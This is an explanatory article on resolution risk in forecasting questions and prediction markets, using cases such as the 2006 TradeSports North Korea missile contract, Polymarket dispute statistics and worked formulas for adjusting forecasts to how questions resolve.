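# Resolution risk: when question wording decides a forecast's outcome

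## How forecasting questions are settled

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities for future events and later reward the people who gave good ones. Metaculus, which has no betting, asks users for probabilities, combines them into a community prediction (a median that gives recent forecasts more weight) and scores each user after the event. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if something happens. If a contract that would pay $100 trades at $42, the implied probability is about 42%. Both kinds of platform need an official declaration of what happened, called the question's *resolution*. It is based on the *resolution criteria*, the written rules for what counts as each outcome. These rules appear below the *headline*, the short question that most readers see. The *resolver* is whoever applies the criteria, which may be a person, a panel, a group of voters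 or a program.

In July 2006 the Dublin exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would fire a test missile out of its own airspace by the end of the month. The contract would pay $100 if that happened, according to *A Predictions Markets Mess* (Fortnow, 2006). On 4 July, US time, North Korea fired seven missiles. North Korea's airspace ended 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, and one missile flew 442 kilometres into the Sea of Japan, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted on the blog Midas Oracle.

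The contract's rules, however, required the US Department of Defense to confirm both the launch and the exit from North Korean airspace. A trader explained the problem in a letter published in National Review. The department had acknowledged the launches and said the missiles landed in the Sea of Japan, but it had not said that any missile left North Korean airspace. Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, had said so on the record, but he did not speak for the department. On 17 July, TradeSports announced that it had asked the department for confirmation, had received none, and would not settle the contract based on unverifiable confirmations from third parties. The economics blogger skirchner (2006) reproduced the statement in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*. TradeSports then settled the contract at $0, the same value it would have had without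 a launch.

Trading had meanwhile continued after the missiles landed. The last price in the National Review letter was 33.5, and hardly anyone trading at that price can have doubted the launch. They were betting on whether a government department would publish a particular sentence, and Fortnow concluded that the market now predicted only that. skirchner noticed heavy selling just after the launches, more than he would have expected from earlier buyers closing their positions, and took it as a sign that some traders knew more than others. Quite possibly the sellers had read the rules and were trading with people who had read only the headline.

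Forecasters use the term *resolution risk* for the chance that a question's resolution won't match whether the event in its headline happened, or that the resolver will void the question. This risk has three sources, and all three were present to some degree in the missile contract.

The most obvious problem is a mismatch between a question's headline and its criteria. TradeSports' headline was about a launch, but its criteria were about a confirmation. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), a design for a later prediction market, describes the events as satisfying the spirit of the contract but not its letter. Criteria can also be too broad. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* gives the example of a question about a deadly incident in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims. The question would resolve Yes if a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat, though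 nobody interested in the territorial dispute had that in mind.

Criteria may also fail to cover what happens. The missile contract had no rule for what to do if the department confirmed the launch and the splashdown but said nothing about the airspace in between. A Metaculus question on whether Russia would order a general mobilization by January 2023 had a similar problem when Russia ordered a partial one.

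The last factor is the resolver's judgement. TradeSports could have reasoned that a missile in the Sea of Japan had left North Korean airspace, but it declined to. Its chief executive, John Delaney, later wrote that the firm had "experienced an issue with our North Korean market definition", in a passage quoted by Midas Oracle, a blog firmly on the losing traders' side. james (2006), in *north korean contract*, a post to a traders' mailing list, defended the decision, arguing that the contract was really about open aggression towards neighbours and that its writers had left it to the Department of Defense to say whether any had occurred. Resolvers can also depart from the text. One reader of Fortnow's post had bet with a bookmaker in 2005 that Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, would not resign or be fired by 15 November. Rove was still in his job on that date, but by the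 reader's account the bookmaker withheld payment because Rove was "still under investigation", a condition that appeared nowhere in the wager.

### One question on four platforms

If someone asked the missile question again today, how easily each kind of failure could occur would depend on where they asked it.

Any logged-in Metaculus user can submit a draft question. Volunteer moderators elected by users review it, typically within a week or two, and either publish it or return it with comments. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives them grounds to object to the 2006 wording. A title should not give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve, and an author who relies on a named source should consider what happens if that source fails. Moderators also reject questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless the subject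 is important enough. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question opens, because people have already forecast on the existing text, and it typically notes any it makes.

Only a Metaculus administrator can resolve a public question, and under the guidelines question authors may not name themselves as judges. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract in its FAQ and follows the written text whenever it can, because two people who have both read the rules carefully should not find that they were forecasting different things. The one exception it allows is to replace a named source that is unavailable with an equivalent, unless the criteria forbid it. That exception might have settled the missile question, but the Department of Defense was available throughout and said nothing, so an administrator would have had to decide whether silence counted as unavailability.

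On Manifold, where users bet a play currency called mana, resolution depends far more on one person. The user who creates a market writes the criteria and normally resolves it too. Traders ask about doubtful cases in the comments, and the site adds AI-written summaries of the creator's answers to the market's description. One 2026 market listed many possible AI events, including a hunger strike against AI by at least three people. A trader asked whether three people on separate strikes would count, and the creator ruled that they had to be on the same one. Another item was a stock-market listing of the AI company xAI. After xAI merged with SpaceX, the creator agreed that a SpaceX listing would count. Both rulings are reasonable, but traders who bought before them could not have found either in the rules.

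Some creators write their own judgement into the criteria. If no clear result arrived in time, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was to resolve to the creator's "subjective credence" that an existing system could have done it, and the creator promised not to trade. By contrast, Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will combat troops from any NATO country be openly present*, a market that Manifold itself manages, automatically copies whatever resolution Metaculus gives to the original question, so it inherits the original's resolution risk along with its wording.

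Polymarket users bet real money, and its contracts settle through an outside system called the UMA oracle. After the event, someone proposes an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it. If someone challenges, or *disputes*, the answer, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. They can also reject a proposal as too early. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, describes voters as starting from the written rules and then considering how a reasonable participant would have understood the market at its launch.

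Prediction markets have not always been consistent about what evidence settles a question. Two 2025 markets, one on the Detroit Grand Prix and one on New York's Democratic mayoral primary, had rules that allowed resolution on a consensus of credible reporting. In the Grand Prix market, the people voting on the resolution rejected the press consensus and insisted on official confirmation. The primary market resolved on press reports without dispute.

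The 2006 problem persists in some Polymarket markets. In those that count a president's executive orders, an order has to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, by noon on the following day. Polymarket Guide reports that the market otherwise resolves No, even if the president signed the order in time. Earthquake markets have a fallback. If a qualifying quake is missing from the US Geological Survey's list at the end of a grace period, another credible source can settle the market. The rules of a 2025 market, listed on the trade-tracking site Struct as *North Korea missile test by July 15*, accept government statements, reports from international monitoring bodies or reputable international media. Under those rules, bets on the 2006 launches would have paid out within days.

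Kalshi, an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, settles its own contracts. It writes each contract and decides the outcome under the contract's terms, with no vote of token holders and no independent author. TradeSports had the same arrangement, but without the American regulator. This arrangement protects traders from the changing opinions of voters, but it leaves the exchange to decide how literally to read a clause.

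### Ambiguous and annulled questions

Sometimes a resolver can defend neither Yes nor No. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes how platforms then either invalidate the question or let an arbiter decide. Metaculus invalidates such questions, and since April 2023 it has used two labels for doing so. It resolves a question as *ambiguous* when it is unclear what happened, and *annuls* it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Older questions are labelled "ambiguous" in both cases.

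The standard example of ambiguity is Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?*, which drew 760 forecasters and set a threshold of 100 soldiers. Some Russian troops certainly entered Kyiv in February 2022, and Metaculus thinks more than 100 probably did, but no evidence was good enough to confirm this. Waiting until the end of the year would not have helped, because the doubt about February had already ruled out No. The question could only resolve as Yes or be voided, so anyone who noticed this had a reason to forecast Yes with great confidence, whatever they believed about the war.

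Some forecasters saw in advance that the Kyiv question might be hard to resolve. In March 2022 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) compared the Metaculus question, then at 92%, with a near copy on the real-money market Insight, which stood at 52%. The only difference the blog could find was that Insight required two media sources for a Yes and Metaculus required one. The two sites also had different forecasters, so the extra source may not explain the whole 40-point gap, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by disagreement about troops alone. In May a separate question opened on whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously (Metaculus, 2022). The 28 people who answered put the chance at 50%, and the Kyiv question did resolve ambiguously.

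A question can resolve ambiguous when its source omits the number needed to settle it. A question on the average price of a ransomware kit (ready-made software for extortion) in 2022 relied on an annual Microsoft report. That year's report left the figure out, the administrators couldn't find a substitute, and the question resolved ambiguous.

Metaculus gives three main causes for annulling a question. One is underspecification, where the author did not foresee an outcome or did not define a term precisely. An example is "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" Researchers define ignition differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy input and output, so people could agree on what an experiment had achieved and still disagree about whether it was ignition. A question about the online publisher Substack's score on Google Trends was also underspecified, because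 the score changes with the date range the user selects and the author had not chosen one.

Another cause is a subverted assumption. Question writers assume, usually without writing it down, that a data source will keep its method or that an organization will keep reporting. Even very dependable sources can fail. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect its consumer-price survey data for October 2025 because the federal government had shut down, so a question that depended on that month's survey figure would have had no figure to resolve to. It is debatable whether such a case counts as annulled or ambiguous, given how Metaculus classed the ransomware question, though the label makes no difference to the forecaster. Metaculus acknowledges in its FAQ that some examples fit more than one category.

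The last cause, a question with no clear way to resolve No, is less obvious and matters more for honest forecasting. Metaculus once had a question on whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. One credible news report would have been enough to resolve it Yes, but resolving it No would have required someone to check the whole industry for losses that the press seldom covers. If administrators resolved such questions Yes when a report appeared and annulled them otherwise, forecasts would be scored only when the answer was Yes. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would then score far better by forecasting 99%. Metaculus annuls these questions even when the event has plainly occurred, so that nobody gains by guessing how the administrators will behave.

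Metaculus also annuls some questions that have no defect. It runs conditional questions, such as "if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?", and routinely annuls a branch when its condition isn't met.

### What a void costs the forecaster

Metaculus does not score questions that are annulled or resolved as ambiguous. Nobody loses points, but people who forecast well get no credit. Metaculus annulled a question with 185 participants about when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. It also annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), about a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, when the community prediction was 90%.

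Manifold's equivalent is to resolve a market as N/A, which returns the stakes. The Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* urges creators to do this only as a last resort, partly because it throws away the traders' work, and to be more reluctant when traders lobby for it. Suspicion of lobbying is sensible because traders who are about to lose gain the most from a refund.

Some Polymarket contracts provide for an even split instead, in which each share pays 50 cents whichever side it was on. Peterson and colleagues adopted the same rule for Augur, where each share in an invalid market with N possible outcomes pays 1/N of the full sum. They chose it because shares on such a platform are tokens that users can transfer directly to one another, so the system cannot reverse the trades and return the money to its original owners.

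Unlike a refund, an even split transfers money between traders. Suppose a contract pays $1 and trades at 90 cents for Yes and 10 cents for No. In an even split, each share pays 50 cents. A trader who bought Yes loses 40 cents a share, while one who bought No gains 40 cents, getting back five times the stake on an outcome priced at a one-in-ten chance.

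## Estimating resolution risk and putting it into a forecast

How much a forecaster should worry about disputes and voids depends first on how common they are. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) has the largest count. It covers 802,863 contracts, nearly all of those that Polymarket listed between January 2023 and May 2026 and later settled. Disputes appear only in the UMA oracle's log, which exists for 529,408 of these contracts. Of those, 1,634 had disputes, or about one in 320 (0.31%).

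Disputes are much more common among heavily traded contracts. Disputed contracts carried 5.8% of all trading volume, and 8.6% of the volume among contracts with a log. In the logged group, the average disputed contract had about 28 times the group's average volume. Traders with more at stake have more reason to challenge a ruling, and a dispute can itself attract trading, so these figures don't show that popular contracts are worse written. But forecasters who work mainly on questions that many people care about should expect a dispute rate well above 0.31%.

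A dispute is also different from a wrong resolution, because voters can uphold the proposed answer, and a contract can resolve against its headline without anyone challenging it, as when an executive order reaches the Federal Register a day late. Separately, 3,491 contracts (0.4% of the full sample) resolved to something other than Yes or No, such as an even split or a void.

### Which contracts people dispute

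Dispute rates vary almost fiftyfold with the source that settles the contract.

| What settles the contract | Contracts | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

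The last figure rests on only 18 disputes. Even so, the general pattern is unsurprising. People rarely argue with a source that reports a number, and they argue more when someone has to interpret press coverage. Contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word had a dispute rate of 1.64%.

These raw rates partly reflect subject matter, since sports contracts differ from political ones in many ways besides their source. To control for this, Mahrous and Di Pietro borrowed a method from epidemiology. They matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source, which gave them 6,520 comparison contracts. They then compared how the two groups were written.

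The most stable difference was readability. Each additional US school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. If that relationship holds over a wider range, rules five grades harder to read have about 2.8 times the odds of a dispute.

Because the matching held source type constant, its effect was estimated in separate models that adjusted for topic and quarter. The odds were about five times as high for contracts with no source that the software could identify as for contracts settled by a mechanical feed.

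Contracts with at least one clause for a special case, such as a postponement or tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among contracts with such clauses, however, those covering more cases had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clause is a warning sign, but removing it would make a dispute more likely. All of these findings are correlations, and nobody has tested them by rewriting a random selection of contracts.

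Even with all of this information, a forecaster can't tell which contracts will end in dispute. The best model in the study had an AUC of 0.78, which means that it gave a randomly chosen disputed contract a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time. It ranks contracts fairly well, but disputes are so rare that most contracts with high scores are never disputed. A review of the riskiest 5% of the logged contracts, about 26,500 of them, would find about 450 disputes, a rate of 1.7%, and miss nearly 1,200 others. The scores can still help a platform decide which drafts to review.

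### Why other published rates are higher

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives a dispute rate of about 1.5% for the UMA oracle, roughly five times the Polymarket figure. That rate is per proposed answer, and one contested contract can go through several proposals. The mix of contracts may also matter. Almost three-quarters of the contracts in the Polymarket sample date from 2026, when the platform was listing huge numbers of short, repetitive ones, such as those on whether a cryptocurrency would rise over the next 15 minutes. People disputed only 0.40% of those.

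Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). This figure counts all annulments, whether or not anyone complained, and may include questions with no defect, such as conditional questions whose condition was never met. Many Metaculus questions are one-offs that stay open for months or years, long enough for sources to disappear and definitions to go out of date.

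Reasonable first guesses are an 8% chance that a one-off Metaculus question is voided and about a 1% chance that a Polymarket contract that depends on press coverage is disputed, or several times that if trading is heavy. Neither number covers questions that resolve without a void or dispute but contrary to what their headline suggests, a risk that a forecaster can estimate only by reading the criteria.

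### Putting the risk into a probability

Let E be the event as an ordinary reader of the headline would understand it. A question can resolve Yes because E happened and the resolver recognized it, or because E didn't happen but something else met the criteria. The probability of Yes is the sum of the two:

P(Yes) = P(E) × P(Yes | E) + P(not E) × P(Yes | not E)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(Yes | E) is the chance of a Yes resolution if the event happens. The same formula works for No and for voids.

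Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a trade agreement by December, and the criteria require both governments to publish the text. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that they will sign. If they do, the question could still resolve No because one government publishes late, or be voided because the two texts differ in a way the criteria don't cover. If they don't, a minor protocol might still technically qualify, and the question would resolve Yes.

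| | Chance | Yes | No | Void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sign (E) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| They don't sign | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 0.566 | 0.344 | 0.090 |

The overall chance of Yes is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.566. The resolution risk is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.04, or about 15%.

The best forecast depends on how the site treats a void. Metaculus doesn't score voided questions, so only the cases that resolve Yes or No matter. Those cases have a total probability of 0.910, of which Yes makes up 0.566, so the best forecast is 0.566 / 0.910 = 0.62. This is also the fair price on a site that refunds stakes. If a void pays half, as on some Polymarket contracts, the fair price of a $1 Yes share is 0.566 + 0.5 × 0.090 = 0.611, or about 61 cents.

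A difference of eight or nine points can turn a good bet into a bad one. At a price of 65 cents, a trader who looked only at the 70% chance of a signing would buy Yes and expect to make 5 cents a share. Under the half-payment rule, the trader would lose about 4 cents a share on average.

### What a quoted probability implies about the event

Someone who reads a published forecast has the opposite problem. They know the probability of Yes and want to know the probability of E. If they accept the chances in the trade example and the site doesn't score voids, they can rearrange the formula. For a quoted probability q:

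P(E) = (0.98q − 0.02) / (0.78 + 0.10q)

| Quoted probability | Implied chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 62% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% |

The correction grows with the quoted probability because, in this example, most of what can go wrong happens after a signing. A quote of 90% means a signing is almost certain. A quote above 91% would contradict the assumptions, since even a certain signing leaves some chance of a No.

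You can't tell from the quoted number how much of it is resolution risk, because a forecast of 62% would be equally consistent with a 62% chance of a signing and perfect criteria. The calculation also assumes that the forecasters read the criteria and allowed for them. If they forecast only the headline, the quoted probability is already their estimate of E, and correcting it would introduce an error.

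### US forces in Iran

In March 2026 Polymarket opened a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) puts its trading volume at $269 million. The criteria, which Struct reproduces, covered much more than the invasion that many people probably took the headline to mean. Any active US military personnel who deliberately set foot in Iran for operational purposes would count, including special forces and those on humanitarian missions. Intelligence operatives, contractors, visiting diplomats and pilots who had been shot down would not.

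Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Iranian forces shot down two US military aircraft, including an F-15E fighter, on 3 April. US special forces went into Iran that night to rescue a crew member. The rescuers counted under the contract's criteria, although the airman himself did not. Someone proposed a Yes resolution, and someone else immediately disputed it. According to *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, an AI-written post by Fi on a traders' forum, the objection was probably that a rescue didn't fit the spirit of a contract that most traders associated with a ground invasion. The UMA oracle settled the contract as Yes on 9 April.

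P(Yes | not E) was the part of the formula that mattered for someone who took E to mean an invasion. If they had put an invasion at 10%, and the chance of a smaller qualifying operation without one at 20%, their forecast should have been 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, nearly three times their estimate for the invasion.

By 5 April, while the dispute was still open, Yes was trading at 99.9 cents, and the last trades in Struct's log are at the same price. Nechepurenko describes a price that fell almost to zero before the Yes ruling, and concludes that the market was wrong about the outcome. That fall matches the No side of the trade log, so the two sides appear to have been swapped.

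Traders therefore expected the oracle to follow the text, and it did. Still, 99.9 cents is a strangely high price during a dispute. One trader in the log spent about $48,200 on 48,250 Yes shares for a possible profit of about $48, which is a good bet only if the chance of a contrary ruling is below one in 1,000.

### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

Two months earlier, Kalshi and Polymarket each had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe reports more than $47.3 million in trading on Kalshi's market about who would perform and over $10 million on Polymarket's.

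Polymarket resolved its contract Yes because she had been there live and in person. Kalshi's rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to point to No. But Kalshi considered it unclear whether she had sung, and used a clause that lets it settle ambiguous cases at its discretion. It froze trading and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while a Yes share on Polymarket paid a dollar. One Kalshi trader who had backed Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for about $3,700. The commission responded that platforms write their own rulebooks.

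If a void market settles at the last price, and a trader expects that price to be about the same as today's price, p, the fair price satisfies p = P(Yes) + P(void) × p. With the numbers from the trade example, p is 0.62, the same as with a refund. But the price can move a long way between the ambiguous event and the freeze, so someone buying beforehand doesn't know what a void will pay.

### Price gaps between similar contracts

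When contracts on different platforms concern the same event and one is cheaper, traders may trust its wording less, so the price gap may be a rough measure of resolution risk. In the trade example, raising P(Yes | E) from 0.80 to 0.95 and leaving P(Yes | not E) unchanged would add about 10 percentage points to the chance of Yes.

Small gaps, however, are normal even when the contracts seem equivalent. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to match contracts among more than 100,000 events on ten platforms. Prices typically stayed 2–4% away from where they should have been after trading costs, even for the most heavily traded matches. In principle, a trader can profit from such a gap by buying Yes on one platform and No on the other, since one of the two will pay $1. But the trader has to put up money on both platforms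 until both contracts settle. If that takes a year, a 3-cent profit on 97 cents is hardly better than the interest on a savings account. Gebele and Matthes conclude that obstacles like this one, rather than disagreement about the event, cause most gaps.

Differences in the rules do explain some price gaps. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on the media networks calling the race, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. Before election night, their prices differed by an average of about 3 cents, and at times by as much as 7. But Kalshi's traders also faced a longer wait for their money, and American regulation kept the two groups of traders partly separate, so the 3-cent gap doesn't measure the chance that the networks would call the race for Trump and someone else would take office.

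Contracts can also look more alike than they are. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The matching software and the human who checked its work both treated the two markets as equivalent.

A gap of a few cents is therefore weak evidence about resolution risk. A gap as large as the 40 points between the two Kyiv questions in 2022 is a good reason to compare the criteria line by line. Two contracts with the same flaw can trade at the same price, so the absence of a gap doesn't mean the risk is low.

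### What to do before forecasting

The first step is to read the resolution criteria before forming a view from the headline. It helps to note who resolves the question, which source they will use and what happens if that source fails. Dense rules and a missing source are warning signs. So is a clause about an unusual case, because the question writer may have foreseen a problem.

The next step is to list the outcomes that fall close to the boundary between Yes and No and give each a rough probability. In 2026 traders disputed a Polymarket contract on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, the rules excluded temporary agreements. Supporters of Yes cited public statements describing the deal as a permanent end to military operations, while opponents replied that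 negotiations were continuing and that parts of the deal would last only 60 days. Peace talks often produce an interim agreement, so a forecaster could have listed one from the start.

If a likely outcome is on the list and the criteria don't settle it, the forecaster should ask the resolver, preferably before taking a position, so that nobody can mistake the question for lobbying. Polymarket has no single person to ask, so the closest substitute is to look up how voters ruled on similar wording.

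When there is no clear answer, the sensible response is to stake less or nothing. In the trade example without voids, suppose that P(Yes | E) is either 0.95 or 0.60, depending on how the resolver reads one phrase. The fair price is 67 cents under the first reading and 43 cents under the second, so a trader who buys at 55 cents can expect to gain about 12 cents a share under the first or lose about 12 cents under the second. Buying several related contracts doesn't spread this risk if they share wording, as contracts that differ only in their deadlines often do.

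Metaculus has no stakes to reduce, so forecasters there can avoid extreme forecasts instead. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that an administrator will read the criteria the other way shouldn't go above 95%, even after the event has happened.

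## Writing and resolving questions: letter, spirit and who decides

Forecasters can allow for resolution risk, but only the people who write and resolve questions can reduce it. Some of them want criteria so exact that the resolver has nothing left to decide, while others want the resolver to be free to follow a question's evident purpose when the criteria go wrong. Two markets from 2022 had trouble for opposite reasons, one with very careful rules and one with hardly any.

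### Student debt and Petrov Day

In February 2022, Kalshi filed the headline question "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" with its regulator (Kalshi, 2022). In the rules beneath it, *SDEBT*, the exchange tried to foresee every kind of forgiveness that Congress or the president might offer. To count, the forgiveness had to be "broad-based", meaning that it had a maximum benefit of at least $5,000 and no limits on eligibility except twelve listed ones, such as an income ceiling. It also had to come through an executive order or a bill that had become law. Kalshi gave ten examples of measures that would count and eight that would not.

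On 24 August President Joe Biden announced student-debt relief that took neither form. Kalshi emailed its traders that if relief came by other means, such as a presidential memo or a Department of Education rule, the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve No. Kalshi apologized for the confusion, though people who had bet based on the headline lost money. The ruling looked perverse at the time, but borrowers never received the relief, because courts later blocked the plan and the Supreme Court struck it down in June 2023.

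Manifold's market was about Petrov Day, which commemorates the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The forum LessWrong marked the day in 2022 with a red button that would take down its front page. Traders bet on what percentage of the day would pass before someone used it. The page went down within a couple of hours, while the market was still near 20%, so anyone who bet on a lower figure seemed certain to win.

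LessWrong's administrators then restored the page, apparently because a bug had let someone press the button without authorization. The market's organizer decided that this takedown didn't count and let trading continue. The price climbed to about 30%, which left those traders facing a loss, until the organizer voided the market and returned everyone's play money.

### Forecasting the resolver

The Petrov Day market prompted a trader who works in finance to write an essay on LessWrong. The trader argued that once an event has happened, anyone who looks at the world and the question should be able to see how the question resolves. If they can't, traders are betting on what the resolver will decide, and the public learns about the resolver from the price.

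The essay's main example was a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. If Ukraine alleged an attack, Russia denied it and the United Nations opened an investigation, the outcome would depend on whom the market's creator believed. A hedge fund with money at stake would do best to study the creator's past opinions of the two countries. The creator had explained in the comments how to handle doubtful cases, but the essay's author at first missed this. The creator planned to void the market or resolve it to a percentage, such as 33% if there seemed to be a two-thirds chance that someone had staged the attack to discredit Russia.

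The essay recommended narrow factual questions, and resolvers who judge the question as written, not as they would have written it had they foreseen the event. One reply cited Kalshi's student-debt contract as a warning. Kalshi had removed as much ambiguity as it could, but the market still failed, because each condition that settles a borderline case can also make the criteria differ from the headline. The same reply suggested adding "for the rest of the day" to the Petrov Day question. A brief takedown would then clearly not have counted, but someone who saw the page down and bet immediately would still have lost.

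Others replied that criteria as detailed as those on Metaculus take longer to write and read, and that many people wouldn't bother to ask their questions if Manifold required them. A member of Manifold's staff said that creators resolved more than 95% of markets without trouble and that regular users learned whom to trust. Loose wording is also adequate for a bet among friends. One participant proposed a small set of carefully specified markets alongside many rougher ones, which seems sensible because a badly worded question does more harm when more people rely on it.

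The essay's author returned to the subject in *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024). A commenter replied that it seemed fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, because traders could allow for it in the price. The author answered by imagining a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's shares and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If the security's price fell by 10%, nobody could tell whether Google had received bad news or Pichai was losing his hair.

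One reply put the true rate for Polymarket at 0.3–1%. Another kept the 5% figure but argued that rulings that go either way at random mostly cancel out for someone who trades in many markets. The author argued more convincingly that ambiguity is most common in controversial events, where the public most needs a trustworthy number. Polymarket's low overall dispute rate fits the smaller estimate, but disputes are more common among its heavily traded contracts, which fits the author's point.

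### Letter, spirit and stated principles

Metaculus treats resolution criteria like a contract mainly for fairness, so that nobody who read them carefully gets a poor score over a difference of interpretation. For the same reason, the background text on a question page cannot override the criteria. Metaculus still allows some common sense, so a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 doesn't cover the 1945 bombings. But when Facebook turned out to have introduced a feature before a question about its introduction opened, Metaculus resolved that question as ambiguous.

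Polymarket Guide gives more weight to intent. Voters should ignore typos when the meaning is clear, and a market on whether someone ate a sandwich excludes hot dogs, even if some technical definition includes them. This protects traders from silly results, but people can disagree about a question's spirit as well as its letter. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading at over $200 million. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders called a suit and others did not. UMA's voters settled on No. Polymarket Guide says the ruling followed the spirit of the market, which it takes to mean a Western-style suit with matching jacket and trousers.

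*Systematizing Epistemics*, a proposal on LessWrong, borrows from accounting to try to combine detailed rules with general principles. American accountants work mostly from rules, while international standards rely more on principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances. Rules suit people who distrust the decision-maker or need to predict the decisions, but they fail when circumstances change. Forecasters want certainty about how they will be scored, whereas readers want to know about the world. A forecast of COVID-19 case counts, for example, can become a forecast of how quickly a country rolls out tests.

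The proposal is to publish the principles that guide resolution before anyone needs them. In the discussion below it, the author said that the resolver should use intent to choose between interpretations when the wording is ambiguous, but that intent should not change the result when the wording is clear. Under those rules, the student-debt contract still resolves No. The Petrov Day market is harder, because someone did use the button to take down the page, but readers can disagree about whether "someone" included an unauthorized user. A critic of the proposal raised this problem of wording that is clear to one person and unclear to another, and also doubted that a flexible approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people.

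In a reply, the author compared two questions about a gun-control bill. The first asks whether Democrats will pass H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate. It is easy to resolve, but it resolves No if Congress puts the same provisions into another bill instead. The second asks whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" that limits or bans straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. This is closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to resolve if a bill does only part of what H.R. 2280 would do. Which question is better depends on how much forecasters trust the resolver. When traders are betting real money and don't know the resolver, the narrow question is safer, provided that its headline is equally narrow.

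### Repairing a question, and what it costs

When someone finds a flaw in an open question, the simplest remedy is to clarify it, but a clarification that changes the meaning penalizes people who relied on the old text. Metaculus is therefore most willing to clarify when a question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when it can fill a gap without changing much. Forecasters have a reason to report problems early, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence from anyone who first raises a problem after a question has closed.

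Rethink Priorities describes several alternatives. The platform can open a corrected question and void the old one, which wastes the work people have done on the old one. It can run both, which divides forecasters' attention and may confuse readers. Or it can stop taking forecasts on the old question and later score it under its original rules, which is fair to the people who answered it. Finding the flaw before launch wastes much less effort, and Polymarket has offered people bounties of hundreds of dollars for doing so.

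If a source disappears, replacing it allows the question to be resolved, but the new source may count things differently. In the student-debt contract, Kalshi reserved the right to replace its named sources if something undermined them. This didn't help traders who had bet on Yes, because the Federal Register and Congress.gov were both working normally. Writers can also rule out a replacement in advance, for instance by saying that the last published value will stand. That makes the resolution more predictable, but the answer is less useful if the last value is a year old.

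Whether it makes sense to replace a question's source depends on the source's role. Sometimes the question is about what the source will report, such as the number of electoral votes a candidate receives according to the Electoral College. In other questions the source is only evidence for the answer, as when a question about COVID-19 deaths cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Metaculus admits that question writers often don't make clear which role they intend.

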